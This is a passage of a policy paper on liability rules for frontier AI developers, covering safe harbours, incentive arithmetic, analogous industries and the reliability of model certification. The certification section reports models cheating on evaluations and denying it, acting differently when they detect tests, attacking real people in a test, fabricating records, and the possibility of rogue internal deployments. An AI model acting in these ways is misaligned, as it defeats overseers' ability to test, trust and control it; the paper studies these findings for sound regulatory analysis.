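| Maximum | At least €700m, or none if national law so provides | A cap well above the developer's own means | None |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes | No |
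| Effect of compliance on a strict liability claim | None | None | None |

Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, justifies the institute's bill by the scale of the possible harm, which he thinks no victim, business customer or insurer could absorb. This is also the best argument against relying on the bill alone, because if no insurer can absorb the loss, the developer probably can't either. The victims in the port case would still recover only about two-thirds of their losses. Trout's proposal addresses this problem, but only if insurers will sell enough cover. Elsewhere, he discusses losses too large for any insurer and suggests government reinsurance or indemnity.

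The model bill might also reach further across borders than one would expect of a state law. It applies if the AI model was available in the state, even if the harm happened elsewhere. Read literally, this would let the ports in B, C and D sue in that state. But American courts might well refuse to apply a state statute to damage abroad, and they often send foreign claimants back to their own courts.

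### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear accident leaves evidence of what caused the harm. Under the Paris Convention, damage counts only if it arose from ionising radiation. In an example from the governments' explanation of the convention, a ship carrying nuclear material runs aground near a resort. If no radiation escapes but frightened tourists stay away, the hotels get no compensation. AI accidents leave no comparable evidence. If a port's database is corrupted, the cause may be the AI model, the port's software, a hacker or a clerk, and claimants would have to prove which before strict liability helped them.

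AI harms also vary far more than nuclear harms. Tran groups nuclear accidents with risks that are relatively simple but have long-lasting effects, while AI harms range from a false bribery allegation against an Australian mayor to attacks on infrastructure. The nuclear definition of damage would also suit the port case poorly. Fishermen can claim for contaminated fish they can no longer sell, but their suppliers cannot claim for lost business. The hauliers in B, C and D would be in much the same position as those suppliers.

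Channelling also works because one company controls the reactor. In the port case, the developer, the ports and perhaps a firm that built the agents shared control. Placing all liability on the developer would simplify the lawsuit but remove much of the other companies' reason to be careful. Trout answers that users can do less to prevent harm as a model becomes more autonomous. This argument is more persuasive for agents that run unattended for days than for a tool whose user checks each output.

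Governments also back nuclear operators financially. Tran questions whether public money should underwrite private AI risks, since the case for doing so is clearer for vaccines or renewable energy. A country might refuse to guarantee the debts of a company whose model mostly harmed foreigners.

One nuclear rule would transfer well to AI. Under article 13, a single court, normally in the country where the accident happened, decides all claims from it, and other members must enforce its judgments without reopening the case. If an accident happens in several countries, a tribunal can choose the courts of the country most closely connected with it and most affected by it. In the port case, that would probably be B. Claimants in C and D could then rely on the logs that B's importers had obtained, if they still had to prove fault.

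The most serious difference between nuclear power and AI is licensing. Nuclear treaties can leave the operator's safety compliance out of damages claims because a regulator has already decided whether the plant may run. Neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. If an AI treaty copied the nuclear rule under these conditions, certified and uncertified developers would owe the same damages after an accident, and in most countries no authority would have had to approve either model beforehand.

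## What the link does to a developer's incentive to take care

Where no authority has to approve a model before its release, the prospect of paying damages is one of a developer's main financial reasons to be careful. A treaty that lowers damages for certified developers weakens this reason and adds another, qualifying for the protection. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how liability and safety rules work together, but they have mostly assumed that victims can still sue a firm that followed the rules. A safe harbour removes that possibility. Whether it makes a developer more or less careful depends largely on how much the developer could pay.

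### Liability, regulation or both

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Liability works better when firms know more about their risks than the authorities do. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or might never face a lawsuit. The fourth factor, administrative cost, often favours liability because courts act only after an accident.

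These factors conflict for frontier AI. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, but a disaster could cost more than a developer owns, and victims may be unable to trace their losses to a particular model.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. In his model, the regulator does not know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Under liability alone, firms take too little care because they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay full damages. When a government uses both, the standard sets a minimum and the threat of damages leads the most dangerous firms to exceed it.

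Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different reason to combine liability with safety regulation. They studied fault liability and assumed that firms can pay damages in full and victims always sue, but that no firm knows in advance how much care a court will demand. The 1987 working paper of the same title, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, explains that extra care benefits a firm in two ways. It makes accidents less likely or less costly, which matters to the firm only if it expects a court to find it at fault, and it makes such a finding less likely. A firm that has little idea how much care the court will demand gets a weak incentive from both benefits and takes too little care. A firm that is almost sure takes slightly too much, because a small extra effort makes it nearly safe from liability.

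A compulsory minimum standard always raises care in this model, so it helps only with firms that would otherwise take too little. The best minimum is lower than the ideal level of care, because the fear of liability makes firms do more than the minimum. The working paper gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology for which firms could hardly predict what courts would demand, and frontier AI is probably another today. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the model's argument needs an additional assumption. Schmitz later objected that a regulator in the model could require the ideal level of care, which would make liability unnecessary.

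*On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) uses a model with strict liability. It assumes that each firm knows how much harm it could do, that the regulator knows only the range of possible harms and how likely each is, and that every firm obeys the safety standard. If all firms are equally wealthy, combining liability with the standard is never better than using the right one alone, which is the standard if firms are poor and liability if they can pay damages. This result requires courts to increase damages to make up for victims who never sue. If only half of them sue, those who do must receive double their losses.

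Combining liability with a safety standard becomes worthwhile when some firms are rich and a large enough share are poor. The standard makes the poor firms take care, while liability makes rich firms do more than the standard requires if they could cause serious harm. The best standard is lower than it would be without liability, because a strict one would force rich firms with nearly harmless products to overspend on safety. Joint use can also be best when accidents kill or badly injure people, because damages cannot fully compensate them, according to *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*.

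None of these models supports a safe harbour. In the joint systems that Shavell, Schmitz, and Kolstad and colleagues recommend, a firm that meets the standard remains liable. Kolstad and colleagues wrote that no court of their time accepted compliance as a complete defence against a negligence claim. If courts did, firms would have no financial reason to exceed a minimum that is deliberately set too low in the model.

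### One safe harbour, two developers

Suppose a model could cause a disaster costing $10 billion, and its developer chooses between three levels of care. Level A costs nothing and leaves a 2 percent risk of the disaster. Level B, which the international standard requires, costs $50 million and leaves a 1 percent risk. Level C adds tests that are not in the standard, costs $80 million in total and leaves a 0.4 percent risk. The total cost to society, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm, is $200 million for A, $150 million for B and $120 million for C, so C is best.

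The table shows what two developers expect to pay for care and damages combined, in millions of dollars. One can pay the full $10 billion. The other has $3 billion and would go bankrupt after a disaster. The safe harbour removes all liability for any developer that meets the standard.

| Developer and rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10bn, strict liability | 200 | 150 | 120 | C |
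| Can pay $10bn, safe harbour at B | 200 | 50 | 80 | B |
| Has $3bn, strict liability | 60 | 80 | 92 | A |
| Has $3bn, safe harbour at B | 60 | 50 | 80 | B |

The safe harbour makes the solvent developer less careful, because it no longer gains anything from the extra tests. The safe harbour also makes the poorer developer more careful, since that developer faces at most $3 billion in damages and would not otherwise spend $50 million to avoid them. The solvent developer saves $70 million from the safe harbour and the poorer one only $10 million, so the firms with the most to gain from lobbying for protection are the ones it would make less careful.

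Victims of the poorer developer may be better off under the safe harbour even though they receive nothing. Under strict liability they face $200 million of expected harm and can expect $60 million in compensation, leaving an expected loss of $140 million. Under the safe harbour they bear all of the expected harm, but it falls to $100 million. This is little comfort to the people who suffer the disaster, but before it happens, the lower risk is worth more to potential victims than the right to sue a company that would be bankrupt.

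On these figures, the safe harbour raises the care only of developers with between $2.5 billion and $5 billion in assets. Richer developers take less care, choosing B where they would have chosen C. Poorer developers stay at A, because meeting the standard would cost them more than it would save in expected damages, which are limited to what they can pay. If all developers are of the two kinds in the table, the safe harbour is better on average than strict liability alone when more than three in eight are of the poorer kind.

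Raising the standard to C would not solve the problem, because a developer will meet a voluntary standard only if the protection is worth the cost. The solvent developer would meet C, but the poorer one would go back to A rather than spend $80 million to avoid an expected $60 million in damages.

A compulsory standard does not have this limit. If a government requires every developer to reach at least B and leaves strict liability in place, the solvent developer chooses C and the poorer one chooses B. Schmitz recommends this combination for firms of unequal wealth. The government would need the power to stop an uncertified release, or at least to fine the developer more than $20 million, the difference between what A and B cost the poorer developer.

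### Protection that sometimes fails

A developer that met the standard could still lose its protection if a court found that its certificate was invalid, that the certifier made a mistake or that the developer's conduct had forfeited its liability cap. Suppose that after a disaster every such developer has the same chance, q, of losing its protection. The solvent developer expects to pay 50 + 100q million dollars at B and 80 + 40q at C, so it returns to C only if q is above one half. The poorer developer expects to pay 50 + 30q at B and 60 at A, so it stays at B only if q is below one third.

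No single value of q gives both developers the right incentive, and an intermediate value can give both the wrong one. If protection fails 40 percent of the time, the solvent developer still chooses B, which costs it $90 million compared with $96 million for A. The poorer developer goes back to A, which costs it $60 million compared with $62 million for B.

A liability cap has the same difficulty. With a cap for developers that meet the standard, the solvent developer chooses C only if the cap is above $5 billion, and the poorer one chooses B only if it is below $1 billion. A cap of $600 million, as in the port case, would lead both to choose B. Drafters could set a higher cap for richer developers, but a large company might then release its models through a subsidiary with few assets. Schmitz considers a similar idea, a standard that applies only to poor firms, and notes that it might violate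 the principle of equal treatment.

A safe harbour does less damage to incentives when a developer loses it because of something it neglected. Suppose a developer at C always keeps its safe harbour, while one that only met the standard loses it with probability q. The solvent developer then chooses C if q is above 30 percent, and the poorer one still stays at B if q is below a third. No drafter could hit a range that narrow, and with other figures there might be no range that achieves both. Still, the calculation supports using a presumption that claimants can rebut by showing which tests the developer skipped, rather than a certificate that courts set aside unpredictably.

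### What insurance changes

Suppose a treaty requires every developer to insure the full $10 billion, and insurers charge premiums equal to the expected harm, which is $200 million at A, $100 million at B and $40 million at C. The poorer developer now faces the same total costs as the solvent one, and both choose C. On these figures, partial cover would also lead a developer to choose C if its assets and insurance together exceeded $5 billion.

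The poorer developer would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because without it the most it expects to lose is $60 million. Once every developer has full cover, a safe harbour only does harm, because insurers would not charge a developer at B for damages it could never owe, and both developers would move from C to B.

The effect of insurance depends on what insurers can observe. If they charge every developer the same premium, taking care saves a developer no money, so every developer chooses A, including the one that would have chosen C without insurance. If they can see only whether a developer has a certificate, they might charge $100 million with one and $200 million without, and both developers would then choose B. Insurance leads developers to take more care than the standard requires only if insurers can judge a developer more closely than the certificate does and are willing to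 sell billions of dollars of cover for a disaster that has never happened.

The next table compares the expected cost to society, in millions of dollars, under each rule.

| Rule | Developer that can pay $10bn | Developer with $3bn |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 120 (C) | 200 (A) |
| Safe harbour at B, or a $600m cap | 150 (B) | 150 (B) |
| Safe harbour at B that fails 40% of the time | 150 (B) | 200 (A) |
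| B compulsory, strict liability unchanged | 120 (C) | 150 (B) |
| Compulsory full insurance, priced by care | 120 (C) | 120 (C) |

### Small aircraft after 1994

Industries where lawmakers or courts reduced liability offer a partial test of this reasoning. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended product liability claims against the makers of small American aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. The limit immediately applied to about 65 percent of the fleet.

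Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes on either side of this age limit, before and after the Act. In their 2008 working paper, they followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. A plane's chance of having an accident in a given year fell by about 11 percent, from a base of 0.74 percent, once its owner could no longer sue the manufacturer. A second test, limited to planes that turned 18 after the Act, gave almost the same figure. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the Act had passed in 1987, which makes it less likely that some other feature of ageing planes explains the result. The published version puts the reduction at 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

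Accidents fell because pilots and owners took more care, since people who cannot sue over an accident have more reason to avoid it. They retired planes sooner and flew far less at night, and the working paper also reports more use of seat belts and flight plans.

This is good evidence about victims but poor evidence about manufacturers. The study can isolate the owners' response because manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could hardly change them. It cannot show whether a manufacturer designs a less safe plane when it knows that its liability will end. The protection from liability also did not depend on meeting a safety standard.

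In the port case, the port operator is the closest equivalent to a pilot, because it decides how long the agents run without supervision. If it could not recover its losses from the developer, it might watch the agents more closely. The importers and hauliers could not do this, because they had no control over the agents.

### Vaccines and medical devices

In 1988 a US compensation programme sharply reduced vaccine makers' liability, while the FDA continued to regulate their products. Philipson, Sun and Goldman, in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, found that vaccine prices fell and found no effect on safety. They argue that where an agency's requirements already bind a firm, liability may raise prices without making the firm invest more in safety. Their study is the best empirical argument for a safe harbour, but it concerns products that need the agency's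 approval before sale, and most countries do not require such approval for frontier models.

For some medical devices, the opposite happened: regulation was relaxed while liability stayed in place. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared device types that the FDA deregulated with types it did not. Severe incidents did not increase, and they fell in settings where liability was higher. Rogers takes this as a sign that liability and standards applied after a device is on sale can partly replace review beforehand. Together with the vaccine study, this suggests that a product can stay reasonably safe when a government relaxes one of the two controls. Neither study tested what happens when both are weak, and a generous safe harbour tied to a poor AI standard would come close to that.

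The 2008 ruling in *Riegel* barred many claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and found that lawsuits over these devices fell after the ruling, compared with lawsuits over high-risk devices that had gone through a lighter review. A legal shield based on approval can therefore reduce litigation, although lawyers tried to get around this one, for instance by alleging manufacturing defects.

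The study provides less evidence on whether the shield reduced care. It compares the safety of devices launched before, during and after major lawsuits. The later devices had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, and these made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Companies also filed more safety-related patents during litigation. Both findings suggest that being sued makes firms more careful, but the study had no data on how often doctors used each device, so a device with fewer reports may have had fewer patients.

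Galasso and Luo also found that what the public knows affects how much liability deters. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of medical device report problems in summaries that it did not publish, covering 5.8 million incidents. Only published reports made lawsuits more likely. An AI treaty under which developers reported incidents confidentially to a certifier could weaken deterrence in the same way, even if it left damages unchanged.

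Litigation also slowed applications to sell new products. Major cases lasted about seven years on average, and while one was under way, the defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new product in the category concerned. Applications recovered about two years after the case ended, and the slowdown did not spread to the company's other categories.

A delay like this is a loss only if the products are worth more than their total cost to society. Suppose the solvent developer in the numerical example expects to earn $100 million from its model. Under strict liability it would not release the model, because even at C it expects to pay $120 million. With the safe harbour it pays $50 million and releases the model, at a total cost to society of $150 million. If nobody else benefits much, society loses about $50 million. If users gain another $80 million, the release is worth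 $180 million, and strict liability would have blocked a product with a net benefit of $30 million. Advocates of a safe harbour often have the second case in mind, but none of these studies can show how common it would be for frontier models.

### Rare disasters

Helland and Tabarrok's data include 1,778 small-plane accidents in 1993 alone, so an 11 percent change is visible within a few years. Researchers cannot make such a comparison for a disaster that almost never happens. In the example, the safe harbour raises the solvent developer's risk from 0.4 to 1 percent per release. Even at the higher risk, there would be a 37 percent chance of no disaster in 100 releases. Researchers would need about 3,000 releases under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

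The firms in these studies were also mostly able to pay for their accidents. The 45 device companies are industry leaders, and a typical plane crash does not bankrupt a manufacturer. The evidence is therefore more relevant to solvent developers than to poorer ones, whose behaviour is the main argument for a safe harbour. The claim that a company unable to pay for a disaster would spend $50 million to avoid liability for it is still a prediction from theory.

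Researchers could learn more by measuring care directly, as Helland and Tabarrok did with night flights and seat belts. If some countries adopted a safe harbour and others did not, researchers could compare how long developers test their models before release, how many tests they run beyond those the standard requires, and how often test results lead them to delay a launch. These figures would be available years before any disaster and would show whether developers stop at the minimum, though not whether extra tests would have prevented harm.

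## Whether frontier models can be certified reliably enough

The incentive calculations depend on a certifier being able to tell which developers met the standard. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), doubted that evaluations could support such certificates. Laboratories and outside testers have since published much more evidence. Most of it strengthens the doubt about testing models, but the evidence on auditing companies is somewhat more encouraging.

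### What a certifier could vouch for

A certifier could claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a port's computer network without human help. To test this, the certifier gives the model tasks of that kind and counts how many it completes.

A certificate could instead be based on the claim that safeguards hold, meaning that the model may be able to do damage but its training, filters or monitoring stop it. Testers try to get past the filters, or put the model in situations where it ought to stop and count how often it does. The port agents' result, stopping in 996 of 1,000 runs, is evidence of this sort. If the ports gave the agents 10,000 such tasks a day and the agents stopped as often as they did in the tests, they would fail to stop about 40 times daily.

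The certifier could instead claim only that the developer follows a process, such as running long unattended tests before each release and sending the results to the officer who approves it. To check this, the certifier would read records, interview staff and repeat some of the tests.

Current methods support claims about process best, because these concern things that people did and usually wrote down. Claims about capabilities and safeguards are harder to support because they are predictions about what a model will do in situations nobody has tried.

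### Showing that a model cannot do something

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length measured by the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out.

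METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

If a treaty refused certificates to models that scored above 50 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol got one would depend on how the certifier scored cheating. The certifier could reasonably count cheating as failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task as set, or as success, because the model obtained the result, which may be all an attacker needs.

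METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a court would weigh an expert's opinion rather than a measurement.

Long tasks are also scarce. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. After it dropped the attempts in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. AISI also found cheating by all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. Most of them did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

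Even an honest result gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. AISI described the December findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a different prompt or better tools, and if a model completes every task, the test was too easy to find its limit. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest cyberattack test. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, one of them in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

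A certifier can be fairly confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model fails even simple tasks, and least confident about the most capable models, which a treaty would mainly concern. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by independent experts and backed by about 30 governments, also warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

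### Whether good behaviour in tests carries over to real use

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which weakens tests of safeguards. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI followed one experimental training run. The share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said this increase seemed to come from capabilities training, whereas the awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to come mostly from safety training. If he is right, developers cannot avoid the problem by changing only one of these kinds of training.

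A model can also mention tests less often while still recognizing them. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but could often tell tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of test awareness in open-weight models and found that they were barely correlated. A standard that set a maximum score for "test awareness" would therefore have to specify which measure it used.

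Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether agents built on six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, with gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

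The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was about. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8 percent, presumably because they took the warning for a trick and ignored it. In a separate experiment, telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results greatly, in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

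*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control simulated robots, points to the opposite conclusion. Models were less often unsafe when their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, behaved unsafely 24 percent of the time when it seemed to suspect a test and 39 percent of the time otherwise. The effect was not uniform, and in one case a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" answer in the test but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

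Two studies from the same month found errors in opposite directions, with tests making models look safer than they are in one and less safe in the other. A certifier therefore would not know whether to raise or lower the required score to compensate. The port agents' 996 stops might overstate or understate how safely they behave at work.

A certifier cannot rely on a model's own account of its intentions. In October 2026 AISI described experiments on Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had acted against real people during an earlier test. When AISI asked, the model agreed that such an attack would be harmful, but it went ahead anyway, and evidence that the target was a real person did not lower its rate of attack (The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). Anthropic responded that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. A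 certifier might be able to test that monitoring more easily than the model's dispositions, since monitoring has a narrower job, but so far the only assurance that it would have worked comes from Anthropic.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a more realistic method, which OpenAI tested using about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases. OpenAI cut conversations with the previous model at a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the replies. After release, it measured how often the new model misbehaved in actual use. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

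Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. One kind was 21 times more frequent than predicted, which Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to flaws in the simulation. The main forecasts also left out Codex and customers who connect their own software to the models, as a port would. An outside certifier would need the developer's private conversation data to run the full method. Forecasts from public chat data were weaker but still informative.

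Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of the work. An isolated test protects outsiders but resembles real use less, and a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

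Tests also become outdated. OpenAI found that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be recognisable as a test to the next, so a certifier could not reuse one set of tests for years. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes supplementing fixed tests with monitoring and with "adversarial auditing", in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. Infobae reports that those searches found models that had used other people's credentials and fabricated records. Such searches are good at finding problems, but a search that finds nothing does not show how many remain.

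### Auditing the company

A certifier can also examine the developer's records, staff and decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far an outsider can rely on an auditor's conclusion. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they would miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
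|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' inner workings, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, ignored policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
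| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Perhaps late 2027 |

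Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Their sample conclusions show why process audits are more reliable. At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, it might report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A rival developer or a claimant's expert could check the AAL-2 conclusion against the records, but could refute the AAL-1 conclusion only by finding the capability.

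Existing audits mostly reach AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first. In it, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared an unredacted copy of its report for this review and again for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In both cases METR mainly judged Anthropic's argument and evidence.

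METR went further in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could have withdrawn silently at any point before approving the use of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships.

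In November 2026 the research group Transluce agreed to send staff into OpenAI for six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as OpenAI intends (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). This arrangement is closer to AAL-2, but it is shorter and covers less.

A liability link would make auditors' work harder by giving developers a strong reason to deceive them. In the port case, the certificate saved the developer $1.4 billion. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them. AAL-4 would address deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues describe it as "treaty-grade", but they judged it infeasible at the time. A treaty could partly compensate by cancelling the protection of any developer that had misled its auditor, much as Michigan's former rule did for drug companies, but claimants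 would then have to uncover the deception themselves.

Even an honest audit can examine the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues warn that components that are safe on their own may form an unsafe system. For example, a model may reliably ask permission in a chat window but overwrite records without asking when a port's software lets it work through a backlog alone. An auditor may also check the company's flagship product and miss a riskier version built for one customer. Audits also go out of date quickly, since a company can change its systems within days.

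A company can also comply on paper without being safe. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research finding that formal compliance procedures let critical safety problems persist in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident. They also cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner was at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly sailed without one. An AI laboratory could likewise follow the industry's usual process exactly and still be careless. Kierans and colleagues nevertheless favour certifying companies' safety governance and documentation, with a liability cap as the incentive to take part. They cite the American nuclear liability law as a model, but that law caps liability for licensed operators generally, regardless of their records.

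An international certifier would also need access to models in other countries. AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 it wrote that no organisation outside the United States could test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The British government said in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

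Few organisations can do such evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on models since March 2023, only two of them from 2026. The developers cooperated in 12, and the other three covered Chinese models whose weights were already public.

### How often a certificate would be wrong

Suppose 10 of 100 frontier models are unsafe, meaning that ordinary use could lead them to cause a disaster. A test catches 80 percent of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 5 percent of the safe ones. It passes 2 unsafe models and 85.5 safe ones, so about 2.3 percent of certified models are unsafe. If the test catches only 40 percent of the unsafe models, it passes 6 of them and the share rises to about 6.6 percent.

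The share of unsafe models is higher among the certified models that come before a court, because a court sees only those that have already caused harm. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and a safe one 0.1 percent. The 2 unsafe models that passed the 80 percent test would cause 0.1 disasters on average, and the 85.5 safe ones would cause 0.0855. Unsafe models would therefore cause more than half of the disasters involving certified models.

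| Share of unsafe models the test catches | Certified models that are unsafe | Disasters from certified models in which the model was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No test, all models certified | 10% | 85% |
| 40% | 6.6% | 78% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 54% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 6% |

The 80 percent test is still very useful before release, because expected disasters would fall by about two thirds if developers withheld every model that failed it. But after a disaster, the certificate is a poor guide to whether the model was safe.

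A presumption of safety should at least be true more often than not. On these figures, that requires a test that catches about 83 percent of unsafe models. A less accurate test might be acceptable if claimants had a real chance to rebut the presumption. Suppose the test catches 80 percent, and claimants harmed by an unsafe model can prove it was unsafe half the time. The presumption then leads to the wrong result in 27 percent of cases instead of 54 percent. Giving claimants the developer's records to help them rebut the presumption could reduce wrong results almost as much as raising the test's catch rate from 80 to 95 percent, and lawmakers already know how to require such disclosure.

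If certification is a complete defence, claimants cannot correct its errors, so the test has to be much better. The test would have to catch about 99 percent of unsafe models for the defence to be wrong in no more than one case in twenty.

These thresholds depend heavily on how much more dangerous unsafe models are than safe ones. If unsafe models caused disasters only 10 times as often, instead of 50 times, a presumption based on the 40 percent test would be right more often than not. Nobody knows the true ratio, or how many frontier models are unsafe.

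Nobody knows what share of unsafe models the tests catch, either. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test catches at least 80 percent of them, a certifier would have to run it on 14 models known to be unsafe, and the test would have to catch every one. Showing that it catches at least 99 percent would take 299 models, again with no misses. Researchers can train models with deliberate flaws for this purpose, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. On present evidence, a complete defence based on tests of the model is hard to justify.

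### Courts make mistakes too

A developer can fairly object that every legal rule produces some errors. Judges and juries know that the accident happened, which may make it seem more foreseeable than it was. They also depend on the evidence they receive, which is why the claimants in C lose under ordinary fault rules. If courts decide a quarter of such cases wrongly, a complete defence would be as accurate as a trial once the test caught about 94 percent of unsafe models, and would save the cost of the trial.

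This argument lowers the threshold from 99 percent to 94, which is still far above what any certifier has demonstrated. A court's task is also easier in one respect, because it has to explain only the failure that occurred, while a certifier must anticipate every possible failure. A court's mistakes can harm either side, whereas every mistake under a complete defence harms the victims.

The developer's better reply is that the court may not need to know whether the model was safe. Under fault liability, the court asks whether the developer took care, and a careful developer can release a model that turns out to be dangerous. An AAL-2 audit is directly relevant to that question because it can detect negligence, ignored procedures and selective reporting. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits could serve as evidence in court.

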